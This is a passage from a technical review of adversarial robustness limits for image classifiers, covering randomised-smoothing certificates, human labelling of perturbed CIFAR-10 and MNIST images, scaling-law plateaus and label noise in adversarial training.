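The best certificates for CIFAR-10 use the ℓ2 norm, but they are still relevant to the ceiling on robust accuracy. If all 3,072 colour values change by 2/255, the perturbation has a Euclidean length of √3072 × 2/255 ≈ 0.435. The ℓ∞ neighbourhood of radius 2/255 therefore lies inside the ℓ2 neighbourhood of radius 0.435. A classifier that is robust in the larger neighbourhood is also robust in the smaller one, so its ℓ2 accuracy at 0.435 is a lower bound on its ℓ∞ accuracy at 2/255.

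These certificates come from randomised smoothing. The method adds Gaussian noise to an input many times, runs a base classifier on each noisy copy and outputs the most frequent label. Let p_A be the probability of that label under the noise and p_B the probability of the runner-up. If the noise has standard deviation σ, the output cannot change within an ℓ2 distance of

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

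Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.25, a certificate at 0.435 requires the classifier to give the right label to about 96% of the noisy copies if it gives the runner-up label to the rest. Researchers estimate the probabilities from a finite number of copies, so each certificate holds only with high probability.

Ordinary networks are poor at labelling noisy images. Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, solve this by first cleaning each noisy copy with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, use the diffusion model itself as the classifier, by checking which label best helps it to reconstruct the image. Both papers list certified accuracies at radii of 0.25 and 0.5, on either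 side of 0.435:

| Source | Test images | Certified at 0.25 | Certified at 0.5 | Straight-line estimate at 0.435 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | 10,000 | 79.3% ± 0.8 | 65.5% ± 0.9 | 69.1% |
| Chen and colleagues | 512 | 82.2% ± 3.3 | 70.7% ± 3.9 | 73.7% |

The ± figures are 95% sampling errors in percentage points, and they treat the test images as a random sample.

Certified accuracy cannot increase with the radius, so the values at radius 0.5 are lower bounds on the accuracy at radius 0.435. The value from Chen and colleagues is 3.2 points above the ceiling, which is within its sampling error. The value from Carlini and colleagues has a much smaller sampling error but is 2 points below the ceiling. Neither value alone refutes the ceiling.

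Both estimates at 0.435 exceed 67.49% by more than their sampling errors. They are probably slightly too low, because certified accuracy in both papers falls faster as the radius grows, so the true curve lies above a straight line. The ℓ2 neighbourhood also contains many perturbations that the ℓ∞ attacker cannot make. The certificates make it very likely that the ceiling is wrong, although firmly refuting it would require the exact value at 0.435 on the full test set.

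Certified accuracies obtained directly for the ℓ∞ norm are still below the ceiling. The student network of Melis and colleagues reaches 65.08% at 2/255, up from 62.84%, which Zhang and Sun reported as the best result of 2023. As with Zhang and Sun's own networks, this shortfall is not evidence for the ceiling.

Attack-measured accuracies are much higher. Bunzel lists 87.28% under AutoAttack for the most robust CIFAR-10 network at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. That is almost 20 points above the ceiling, at a radius larger than 0.435. The 75.28% record at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 is also above it, although the attacker there has four times the budget. (The newest network in the benchmark dates from 2024, so there may be better ones.)

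These figures are upper bounds, so they do not strictly refute the ceiling. But for the ceiling to hold, AutoAttack must have missed a successful perturbation for about one test image in five in the ℓ2 case and about one in thirteen in the ℓ∞ case.

### Other reasons for low robust accuracy

If the data do not limit robust accuracy to about 67%, one possible reason it is so much lower than ordinary accuracy is a shortage of training data. Bhagoji and colleagues calculate the lowest average error that any learning method can reach from n examples of two Gaussian classes. The method can use the fact that the class means are opposite and the typical size of their coordinates, but it has to estimate the means themselves from the examples.

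Suppose there are 3,072 coordinates with noise of variance 1, and each coordinate's mean is itself drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.05. For an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, their result gives approximately:

| Training examples | Lowest ordinary error | Lowest robust error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.8% | 38% |
| 400 | 2.5% | 19.5% |
| 1,000 | 1.0% | 11.6% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 6.2% |
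| Unlimited | 0.3% | 5.6% |

The last row gives the Bayes error and R*. With 400 examples, the robust error is about 14 points above its limit, while the ordinary error is about 2 points above. Coming within one point of the limit takes about 740 examples for ordinary classification and about 6,000 for robust classification. An attacker can exploit small errors in the estimated means because thousands of them add up, while an unperturbed input rarely lines up with them. A dataset large enough for high ordinary accuracy can therefore be much too small for robust accuracy.

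CIFAR-10 provides some direct evidence of this. Carlini and colleagues list results for SmoothAdv, which combines randomised smoothing with training on attacked images. Extra training data raised its certified accuracy from 57.6% to 63.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and from 67.4% to 74.9% at 0.25. R* does not depend on the training set, so the data distribution cannot have limited accuracy to the lower figures.

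Networks also generalise much worse under attack than on unaltered images. Yang and colleagues compared several training methods on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031. Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images, reached 93.5% accuracy on attacked training images but only 43.5% on attacked test images. TRADES, which penalises changes in the network's output within the neighbourhood, reached 91.2% and 48.6%.

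Yang and colleagues conclude that the training methods cause the gap between training and test accuracy, but a high R* could also cause it. In the artificial example with 3,072 uniform numbers, a classifier can be robustly correct on every training input, yet no classifier can exceed 93.7% on new inputs.

On the same test set and at practically the same radius, the best accuracy measured under attack has since risen from the 48.6% that TRADES reached in this comparison to 75.28%, even though the newer figure was measured with AutoAttack, which is stronger than the attack Yang and colleagues used. Most of the shortfall in their experiments therefore seems to have come from the networks, the training methods or the amount of data.

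Narrowing the gap between training and test accuracy under attack does not always raise test accuracy much. Yang and colleagues also tried dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. With TRADES, dropout reduced the gap from 42.7 to 26.5 points, mostly by lowering accuracy on attacked training images from 91.2% to 78.8%. Accuracy on attacked test images rose by only 3.7 points. With adversarial training, the gap also shrank, but accuracy on attacked test images fell slightly.

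At larger budgets, networks can fail to fit even their training images. Dai and colleagues trained TRADES networks to distinguish planes, birds and ships, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images per class. At an ℓ2 budget where the optimal error was still close to zero, the networks could do little better than 60% error, compared with 67% for a classifier that always gives the same answer. Larger networks helped slightly at small budgets and not at all at large ones. Because the networks failed on the images they were trained on, neither too little data nor a high R* for the wider distribution can explain the error.

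Certified accuracy is also lower because many methods train the network to be easy to verify. At 2/255, this apparently left the student network of Melis and colleagues 9.5 points below its teacher in ordinary accuracy and 4 points below it under AutoAttack.

Randomised smoothing has no such requirement, since it treats the base classifier as a black box, and its results have improved faster. In a comparison by Chen and colleagues, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 rose from 43% for the 2019 version of the method to 70.7% for their own 2024 version. The kind of certificate may therefore explain much of the slow progress in ℓ∞ certificates that prompted Zhang and Sun's calculation.

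## Perturbations that change what people see in an image

We need human judgement to determine whether an unrecorded image close to a photograph of a cat would look like a dog, because we can't infer this from the distances between recorded images. Researchers have asked people to label unperturbed images, which shows how ambiguous the images are to begin with, and perturbed ones, which shows whether small changes alter what people see.

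### Votes on unperturbed images

The main evidence on ambiguity is CIFAR-10H, the set of human votes on the CIFAR-10 test images. Peterson and colleagues recruited 2,571 paid workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each person chose one of ten labels for each of 200 images, 20 from each class. The researchers asked them to be fast as well as accurate, and the average session took 15 minutes, or less than five seconds per image. An obvious image appeared after every 20 as an attention check, and the researchers discarded the votes of the 14 people who scored below 75% on these. Each image received between 47 and 63 votes.

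CIFAR-10 was chosen for CIFAR-10H partly because its images are blurry. People make so few mistakes on sharp photographs that a few dozen votes per image would hardly vary. The amount of disagreement in CIFAR-10H is therefore a poor guide to how much people disagree about larger images.

Replacing the posterior with the vote shares in the formula for β gives an estimate of the Bayes error. Ishida and colleagues prove that, for two classes, this estimate is correct on average if the vote shares equal the true posterior. Zhang and Sun's 5.2% for CIFAR-10 is such an estimate, and it seems far too high. One reason is that the annotators saw shrunken pictures, but vote shares can also differ from the posterior in other ways.

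Careless clicks raise the estimated Bayes error. If people clicked at random 3% of the time, a set of perfectly clear images would appear to have a Bayes error of 2.7%. The limited number of votes lowers the estimate. When two classes are equally likely for an image, the class that happens to get more votes will receive about 56% of 51 votes on average, so the estimated error for that image will average about 44% instead of 50%.

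A more basic problem is that the share of annotators who choose a label can differ from the probability that the label is correct. Suppose that 60% of all images that look like a certain blur are cats and 40% are dogs. Annotators who knew this and wanted to be right would all answer "cat", so the estimated error would be zero, although the true error at that image is 40%. Conversely, people can disagree about an image that a better observer could label with certainty from its pixels. Ushio and colleagues warn of similar distortions when annotators are subjective or when language models supply the votes.

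### Label uncertainty

Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, compare the votes with the label recorded in the dataset. Let η_k(x) be the share of votes for class k, and let c be the recorded label. The label uncertainty of the image is

LU(x) = 1 − η_c(x) + max_{k≠c} η_k(x)

The label uncertainty of an image ranges from 0, when everyone agrees with the recorded label, to 2, when everyone agrees on a different one. The label uncertainty of a set is the average over its images.

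Suppose 51 people vote on an image that a dataset labels as a cat, and 30 choose cat, 15 dog and 6 frog. The label uncertainty is 1 − 0.59 + 0.29, or about 0.71. If the dataset's label were dog, it would be 1 − 0.29 + 0.59, or about 1.29. A value above 1 means that another label received more votes than the dataset's label. The image contributes 0.41 to the estimate of the Bayes error in both cases, because that estimate does not depend on the dataset's label.

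More than 80% of the CIFAR-10 test images have a label uncertainty below 0.1, and about 2% exceed 0.7. (The paper also puts some 400 images above 1.2, which cannot be right, since 2% of the test set is only 200 images.)

Networks tend to misclassify images whose labels are more uncertain. For the robust networks listed in RobustBench, misclassified images have an average label uncertainty between 0.17 and 0.23, compared with less than 0.1 for the whole test set. Even so, people have little trouble with most of the images that these networks get wrong. Label uncertainty is never smaller than the share of votes against the recorded label, so on average at least 77% of the votes on a misclassified image support its recorded label.

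Zhang and Evans also estimate how robust a network can be at a given ordinary error rate. If a network is wrong on a set of inputs E, an attacker can succeed at every input within ε of E, so the robust error is the probability of this enlarged set. This definition counts an output as wrong if it differs from the perturbed input's own label, which matches the standard definition only when perturbations leave labels unchanged. For a network with an ordinary error of at least α, the robust error is lowest when E is the set with probability at least α whose enlarged set has the smallest probability.

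Earlier calculations of this kind ignored labels, so the best E could be an isolated cluster of perfectly clear images, which no sensible network would get wrong. Zhang and Evans add the condition that E must have a label uncertainty of at least 0.17, like the errors of real networks. They search for E on half of the CIFAR-10 test images and measure its enlargement on the other half. For α = 5%, the estimated limits on robust accuracy are:

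| Norm and ε | Labels ignored | Label uncertainty at least 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| ℓ2, 1.0 | 92.2% | 87.8% |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

The best robust network at the time had an ordinary error of 8% and a robust accuracy of 66%. With α set to that error, the limit on robust accuracy at 8/255 is about 82%.

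These figures depend on an assumed rate of ordinary errors, and raising that rate from 5% to 8% lowers the limit by about nine points. A network with fewer ordinary errors could exceed them, so none of them is a ceiling set by the data. Because the search adds one box or ball at a time, it can miss a better E, and the true limit may be higher even for networks with the assumed error rate.

Another experiment in the same paper measures the effect of ambiguity more directly. Zhang and Evans let a robust network decline to classify the 2% of test images with a label uncertainty above 0.7, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. These figures imply that the 200 uncertain images account for about 170 of the network's 4,050 robust errors, or 4%. If ambiguity explains many more of the errors, the perturbations must create the additional ambiguity.

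### Digits that become other digits

The clearest demonstration that small perturbations can change what people see comes from handwritten digits. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for small changes to MNIST images that make people see a different digit. Their program took a test image, found the closest training image of another digit after small rotations and shifts, and altered the test image toward it within a set limit on perturbation size. One of the researchers also altered 50 images by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

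Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. A change counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new digit:

| Budget | Altered by the program | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| ℓ∞, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |
| ℓ0 (number of pixels changed), about 26 on average | 55% | – |

Careless labelling cannot explain these rates, because all the participants agreed on 98 of 100 unaltered digits. However, the budgets are large; an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4 lets every pixel change by 40% of its range. The difference between 37% and 88% shows that an automatic search can miss most of the possible label changes, so finding none for an image is only weak evidence that none exists within the budget.

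The same experiment shows that changed labels need not lower robust accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified robust accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. Its outputs matched people's answers on only 12% of the digits altered by hand within this budget. The certificate is still valid because it concerns the original digit, and the network keeps outputting that digit even where people see another one. R* on MNIST is therefore at most about 13%, even at a budget that can change what people see in most images.

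This is possible because the altered digits are unlike anything in the dataset. MNIST images are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suspect that even an infinitely large MNIST might not include the altered ones. A network can also rely on features that predict the label within the dataset but mean little outside it. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and remains one under perturbations of 0.4, although it has little to do with what makes a digit an 8.

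Relying on such features moves networks further from human judgement. On the successful perturbations at a budget of 0.3, an ordinary network's predictions matched people's labels 33% of the time, while those of a network trained to withstand attacks of that size never matched.

No choice of ε solves this problem, because a norm does not measure how similar two images look. In one of the paper's examples, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19 replaces a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, while a random change of the same norm is invisible. Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a better distance is as hard as classification. With a distance that always placed images with the same label closer together than images with different labels, one could classify any image correctly by copying the label of its nearest neighbour.

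### Photographs that people put in another category

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, tested whether attacks on neural networks also change what people see. They perturbed 224×224-pixel photographs from nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab, by attacking either an ordinary network or one trained on attacked images. The 119 participants saw each picture for a fifth of a second and then chose a category. The researchers corrected for inattention by measuring how often each person failed to tell a circle from a triangle.

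When perturbations with an ℓ2 budget of 30 came from a robustly trained network, about 90% of people's answers no longer named the original category. When the attack aimed at a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random guessing. Attacks on an ordinary network hardly affected people, and neither did blending in a real photograph of the target category within the same budget. Varying the viewing time between 0.1 and 0.8 seconds made little difference.

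A budget of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two photographs, and random noise of length 30 does not change people's answers. But it allows much larger perturbations than the usual attacks do. It permits a root-mean-square change of about 20 brightness steps per colour value, while an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 could produce a perturbation of length 12.2 at most on such a photograph. The effect begins below 12.2, since the share of answers naming the target category passed 10% at a length of about 9.

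The two networks probably differ because an ordinary network reacts to patterns that people do not notice. Robust training removes much of this sensitivity, so an attacker has to alter features that people also use, such as outlines and textures. However, Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations had to be about twice as large for people as for the robust network to have the same effect.

### The predicted plateau near 90%

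The main evidence for CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* by Bartoldson and colleagues. They argue that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, and that people also reach only about 90% because some attacked images no longer fit their labels.

The first part of the argument is a scaling law, a formula for how a network's loss falls with more resources. They trained eight sizes of one network design on between 5 and 100 million computer-generated images and fitted

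L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48

where N is the number of adjustable parameters in the network and D the number of training images. The constants apply to generated images of perfect quality, and the researchers estimated them by comparing image generators of different quality. The loss L combines performance on ordinary and attacked images. A second fit converts it into accuracy under attack:

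accuracy ≈ 1.2575 − 0.7496 L

With 300 million parameters and 100 million perfect images, the formula gives a loss of 0.68 and an accuracy of about 74%. As N and D grow without limit, the first two terms disappear, so the loss approaches 0.48 and the accuracy approaches 89.8%.

This plateau is a long extrapolation. By the paper's estimate, reaching human performance would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as its largest training run. The result also depends on which equation is fitted. Another formula in the paper fits the data with a final loss of 0.52, which the same conversion turns into about 87%. The constant also describes only one network design and one way of training it, so a better design or training method could exceed the plateau on the same data.

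The second part is the human study, which used the 2,629 attacked images that the best network got wrong. The network's accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.71%. Three members of the research team labelled all of these images, in batches of 100 over several days, and marked their confidence in each answer as low or high. They then labelled the original versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images and got 44% right.

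Calculated from the published totals, the three people's average accuracy on the attacked images was about 64%. If they had also correctly classified all 7,371 attacked images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full test set would be 90.46%. Nobody checked that assumption, and it is generous because people make some mistakes even on unperturbed images.

Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 of the 2,629 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most participants chose the same wrong class, as if the picture now showed something else. The others showed nothing recognisable. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy is 79.49% and estimated human accuracy is 96.46%.

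The random choice of test images makes the 7.27% share of invalid images uncertain by only about half a percentage point. The choice of participants matters more. The participants were three colleagues who knew the purpose of the study, and three people are too few to estimate how much answers vary between people.

The only later observation of this kind in the sources is informal. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture audience that looked at images attacked with a budget of 8/255 and picked the attack's target class from a short list. This supports the claim that such images exist, but a short list makes agreement easier, and the demonstration doesn't show how common such images are. The effect seems well established at about three times that budget. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which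 perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10.

The two figures of 90% measure different things, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. The scaling law predicts a future network's accuracy against attacks on itself, while the human figure is people's accuracy against attacks on a present network. Attacks on a more robust network would probably mislead people more often. An invalid image also does not make an error unavoidable, as the certified MNIST network shows.

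### How many lost points changed labels can explain

The network in the human study misclassified 26.3% of the test images under attack. It misclassified 6.3% without any perturbation, so the attack added 20.0 percentage points to its error.

People's errors also have to be split in this way. On the attacked images they were wrong often enough to lose 9.5 points. But their accuracy on these images was only 25% lower than on the original versions, so they must have misread many of the originals too. Depending on whether the 25% is a difference in percentage points or a relative one, those mistakes account for 3 to 4 points:

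| | Network | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| Points lost on the original images | 6.3 | 3 to 4 |
| Further points lost to the attack | 20.0 | 5.6 to 6.6 |
| Total | 26.3 | 9.5 |

Perturbations that mislead people therefore account for roughly 6 of the 20 points that the network lost under attack. Counting invalid images instead gives a similar answer. If the network had been right on all 727, its robust accuracy would have been 81%, still 19 points below 100%. The same correction would raise the current record of 75.28% to at most 82.6%, if the invalid images were the same.

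The correction may be too large, because an attack stops once it has fooled the network, and for some of the 727 images a different perturbation might have fooled it while leaving the object recognisable. It could also be too small, because an image counted as valid if a single person answered confidently and correctly, and a stricter rule would have excluded more images. Even if every error by an average person counted as a changed label, about 17 of the 26.3 points would still come from images that people can recognise.

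Perturbations that change what people see may also matter during training. Bartoldson and colleagues show an attack, of the kind used in training, that turned an image of a horse into something between a horse and a dog. A network trained on that image would still have to learn to label it a horse.

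## Label noise in adversarial training

R* describes the best possible classifier. Trained networks probably fall well short of it on image data, and label noise in their training data is one possible reason. Adversarial training may itself add some of this noise, because it keeps an image's label even when a perturbation has changed what people see in the image. The rest comes from ordinary labelling mistakes that a network memorises.

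### Perturbed images with inherited labels

Adversarial training repeats four steps:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Search the perturbation neighbourhood of each image for a change that raises the network's loss, usually with about ten steps of projected gradient descent.
3. Give each perturbed image the label of its original.
4. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed images.

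One pass through the training set is an epoch, and training often takes 100 or more. The perturbations differ from one epoch to the next because the network has changed in the meantime. In symbols, the method looks for parameters θ that solve

min_θ Σ_i max_{‖δ‖≤ε} ℓ(f_θ(x_i + δ), y_i)

where ℓ is the loss, f_θ is the network and δ is the perturbation. The label y_i does not depend on δ.

Dong, Liu and Shang (2021) argue in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* that giving a perturbed image the label of its original introduces label noise. Suppose an image has a true posterior probability of 0.95 for "cat", and a perturbation lowers it to 0.70, with "dog" making up the rest. Among 100 such images, about 95 are labelled "cat" based on the originals, but only about 70 are cats after the perturbation, so at least about 25 labels are wrong.

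Their lemma generalises this count. It measures the mismatch between the assigned and the true label distribution by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities. In the example this is ½ (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.25. For N training examples, the following holds with probability 1 − δ, where δ is now a small chance of failure:

share of wrong labels ≥ average total variation distance − √(ln(2/δ) / 2N)

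The last term allows for chance and is only 0.6 percentage points for 50,000 images at 95% confidence. The true share can be higher than the bound. In the example, 32% of the labels would differ if the assigned and true labels were independent.

This noise does not raise R*, because robust accuracy is measured with the same inherited labels. In the example, "cat" is still the most likely label. But the noise can make learning harder. The network has to output "cat" confidently for an image that partly resembles a dog, while other training images with similar features are labelled "dog". The network can fit both by memorising incidental details of individual images, but this does not help on new ones.

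Dong and colleagues also estimate how much noise to expect. If q is the average posterior of the assigned labels, their lower bound on the noise grows in proportion to ε(1 − q) for small ε. Larger perturbations and more ambiguous images should therefore produce more noise. However, the theorem assumes that the posterior curves in every direction throughout the neighbourhood. This assumption fails wherever the label is certain in the whole neighbourhood, as it may be for many clear photographs, so the theorem does not guarantee any noise there.

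That theorem covers attacks on an ideal classifier that outputs the true posterior. To extend it to real networks, the paper proves that an adversarially trained network's outputs approximate the true posterior, with an error that depends on how many balls it takes to cover the training images. When the balls are the size of the usual perturbation neighbourhood, nearly every CIFAR-10 image needs its own ball. The bound on the error is then above 4, which is uninformative because the error is a total variation distance and can't exceed 1. The case for label noise on real images therefore rests on experiments.

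### Robust overfitting

The experiments concern robust overfitting, which often occurs during adversarial training. Accuracy on attacked test images peaks and then falls, while accuracy on attacked training images keeps rising. Dong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network, on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Its robust accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 47.35% and had fallen to 41.42% by epoch 160, while its ordinary accuracy rose from 82.67% to 84.91%.

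Label noise is a familiar cause of overfitting in ordinary training. To find out whether perturbed images have the same effect, researchers perturbed 5,000 CIFAR-10 training images once, by attacking an adversarially trained network, and kept the images fixed. A new network trained on these images without further attacks clearly overfitted when the perturbation radius was 16/255. Networks trained on the original images or on images with Gaussian noise did not, even when the noise had a magnitude of 80/255.

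Robust overfitting therefore does not depend on attacking the network again in every epoch, and large changes to the pixels are not enough to cause it. The experiment does not show that the true labels changed, because nobody asked people to label the perturbed images. An attack adds patterns that a network associates with other classes, and these could make the images hard to fit whether or not people see anything different. The experiment also used twice the usual perturbation radius.

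The results of two further experiments are consistent with the predicted effects of radius and data quality. Robust overfitting faded at small radii, and at 8/255 it faded when the training set contained only high-quality images. The researchers scored quality by the probability that an ensemble of trained networks assigned to the recorded label. This score cannot distinguish an ambiguous image from one that is clear to people but difficult for networks.

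Very long adversarial training gives another parallel with label noise. In a large network, robust test error rose, then fell again after 1,000 epochs. Earlier work had reported this second fall in ordinary training, often only after researchers added many wrong labels. In a medium-sized network, the error rose without falling again, and in a small network it fell throughout.

### Correcting the labels

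If inherited labels cause the overfitting, better ones should reduce it. Dong and colleagues first train one network adversarially and then use its outputs to label perturbed images for a second network of the same design. The new label of a perturbed image x′ is

λ · f(x′; T) + (1 − λ) · original label

Here f(x′; T) is the first network's class probabilities after dividing its scores by a temperature T. A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. The weight λ determines how much the new label differs from the original. If the original label is "cat", the first network gives "cat" a probability of 60%, and λ is 0.8, then the new label is 68% "cat", and the other classes share the remaining 32%.

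The method chooses T and λ to minimise the loss on perturbed images outside the training set. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 it chose T = 1.47 and λ = 0.8. The robust accuracies under AutoAttack were:

| Data and network | Labels | Best | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Original | 47.35% | 41.42% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Corrected | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 (larger) | Original | 52.29% | 46.04% |
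| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 (larger) | Corrected | 54.17% | 53.71% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Original | 24.79% | 19.75% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | Corrected | 26.36% | 26.24% |

(CIFAR-100 is a similar dataset with 100 classes.)

At the end of training, the corrected labels add between 6 and 8 percentage points of robust accuracy. Stopping at the best epoch with the original labels achieves most of that gain, and its only drawback is some loss of ordinary accuracy. Compared with that best epoch, the corrected labels add less than 2 points, and only 0.25 points with TRADES.

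Even with corrected labels, the ResNet-18's best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 35 points below its ordinary accuracy, so the noise this method removes can explain only a small part of the gap. Some noise surely remains, because T and λ are the same for every image and correct the first network's confidence only on average. Dong and colleagues say that learning the true label distribution of each perturbed image is an open problem.

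### Hard images with correct labels

More recent work traces robust overfitting to particular training images, and much of it suggests a cause other than wrong labels. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) ranked the CIFAR-10 training images by how often a network misclassified them during training. Removing the 10,000 hardest images raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, although ordinary accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%.

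They also trained networks on only the hardest or only the easiest 10,000 images and measured accuracy on the test set:

| Training images | Ordinary training, ordinary accuracy | Adversarial training, ordinary accuracy | Adversarial training, robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| 10,000 hardest | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

Ordinary training works almost equally well on both sets, so most of the hard images must have correct labels. Adversarial training on the hard images fails, with robust accuracy below the 10% that always guessing the same class would achieve. This result is consistent with the mismatch lemma, because a label that is right for the original image may be wrong after the perturbation. It is equally consistent with the labels staying right but the images' distinguishing features being too weak to survive an attack.

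Networks apparently fit these images by memorising them. An adversarially trained network reached up to 100% accuracy on the 5,000 hardest images when they were in its training set, and 0% when they were not. The 0% is partly due to selection, since Lee and colleagues chose images that networks tend to get wrong. Giving these 5,000 images random labels hardly changed robust accuracy on the test set, whereas giving the 5,000 easiest images random labels reduced it. The network evidently learned little about withstanding attacks from the hard images.

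Removing images also discards useful information, and the best number to remove depends on ε. Lee and colleagues therefore keep all the images but soften their labels, moving more probability to other classes for harder images. In a simpler version, they softened only the labels of the hardest images, by a fixed amount. Robust accuracy rose about as much as when they removed those images, and ordinary accuracy fell less.

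Lee and Chung's *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives direct evidence that how hard an image is to learn depends on the network. For each of four network designs, they trained 60 networks with six methods and counted the CIFAR-10 training images that all 60 misclassified at their most robust epoch. The smallest design had 8,979 such images out of 50,000, and the largest had 1,559. A wrong label would be wrong for networks of any size, so Lee and Chung conclude that limited capacity causes most of the failures. However, larger networks memorise more easily, and some may have memorised a few wrong labels by that epoch.

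They also prove that robust overfitting can occur without any wrong labels. In their model, most images contain a robust feature that the network can learn, and a few contain only a robust feature that it cannot represent. Once the network has learned the first feature, only the second group still produces large losses. The network reduces these losses by memorising random details of those images, and an attacker can exploit this on new images. The robust error then stays near 50% or above, even though a robust classifier exists.

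This explains why soft labels from a robust teacher sometimes fail. Lee and Chung compared two teachers, using five methods of training the student. Between its peak and the end of training, the students' robust accuracy fell by an average of 0.53 points when the teacher was uncertain about the images that students could not learn, and by 7.23 points when it was confident about them. Final accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 50.59% with the uncertain teacher and 40.68% with the confident one. Across many teachers, the more robust ones tended to produce less robust students.

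Both explanations predict that less confident labels should help on hard images, so the success of soft labels does not favour either one. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) notes that there is still no unified account of why soft labels improve peak robustness and reduce robust overfitting. *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports better overall robustness and a better trade-off with ordinary accuracy using modified labels, and *Towards Class-wise Fair Adversarial Training via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2025) adjusts label softness for each class to make robustness more equal between classes.

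Human votes would be a more independent source of labels than another network. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) trains networks on the spread of people's answers, including votes from CIFAR-10H, and finds that overfitting starts later than with single labels, without a loss of accuracy. That work used ordinary training. Repeating it with votes on perturbed images would test the label-noise explanation directly.

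### A radius above which labels become wrong

If perturbations make labels wrong, there should be a radius at which this begins. Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, a study from Heriot-Watt University, estimate it from the training images alone. (They write R* for this radius, which is unrelated to the optimal robust error.) For CIFAR-10, the calculation goes as follows:

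1. For each training image, find the 3,072 nearest images of another class, as many as an image has colour values.
2. Among all weighted averages of these images, find the one closest to the original image.
3. Record the Euclidean distance to this blend, and repeat for every other class.
4. Take the smallest distance in the whole dataset as the threshold.

A blend of dog photographs may lie closer to a cat photograph than any single dog photograph does. If the blend looks like a dog, or like nothing in particular, then training the network to call it a cat introduces label noise. The ℓ2 results are:

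| Dataset | Half the class separation | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.788 | 0.255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.799 | 0.906 |
| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |

A later table in the paper gives 1.003 and 0.525 for SVHN, without explanation. Kienitz and colleagues claim that for common benchmarks their threshold is below half the class separation (the radius of the first conflict), but this is true only for SVHN and CIFAR-10.

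The CIFAR-10 threshold of 0.578 is above the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5, so training at that radius should not introduce this kind of noise. The threshold is the minimum over the whole dataset, so a radius slightly above it may affect only one image. Out of 450,000 combinations of an image and another class, only 132 have a blend closer than 1.375.

The researchers looked at some of these 132 blends and found that most were strongly blurred, with no clearly recognisable object. But a distance of 1.375 changes each colour value by only about six brightness steps on average. If the blend shows nothing recognisable, the original photograph probably had very little contrast too, and its label may have been doubtful before any perturbation.

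When the paper converts the threshold to the ℓ∞ norm, it counts one value per pixel instead of three. It calculates that changing 340 of an image's 1,024 pixels by 8/255 would exceed the threshold length of 0.578, but that changes of 4/255 could not, because they would have to cover 1,360 pixels. With all 3,072 colour values available, an ℓ∞ attacker can exceed the threshold at any radius above about 2.7/255. Even then, the attacker can reach a particular blend only if no colour value has to change by more than the radius.

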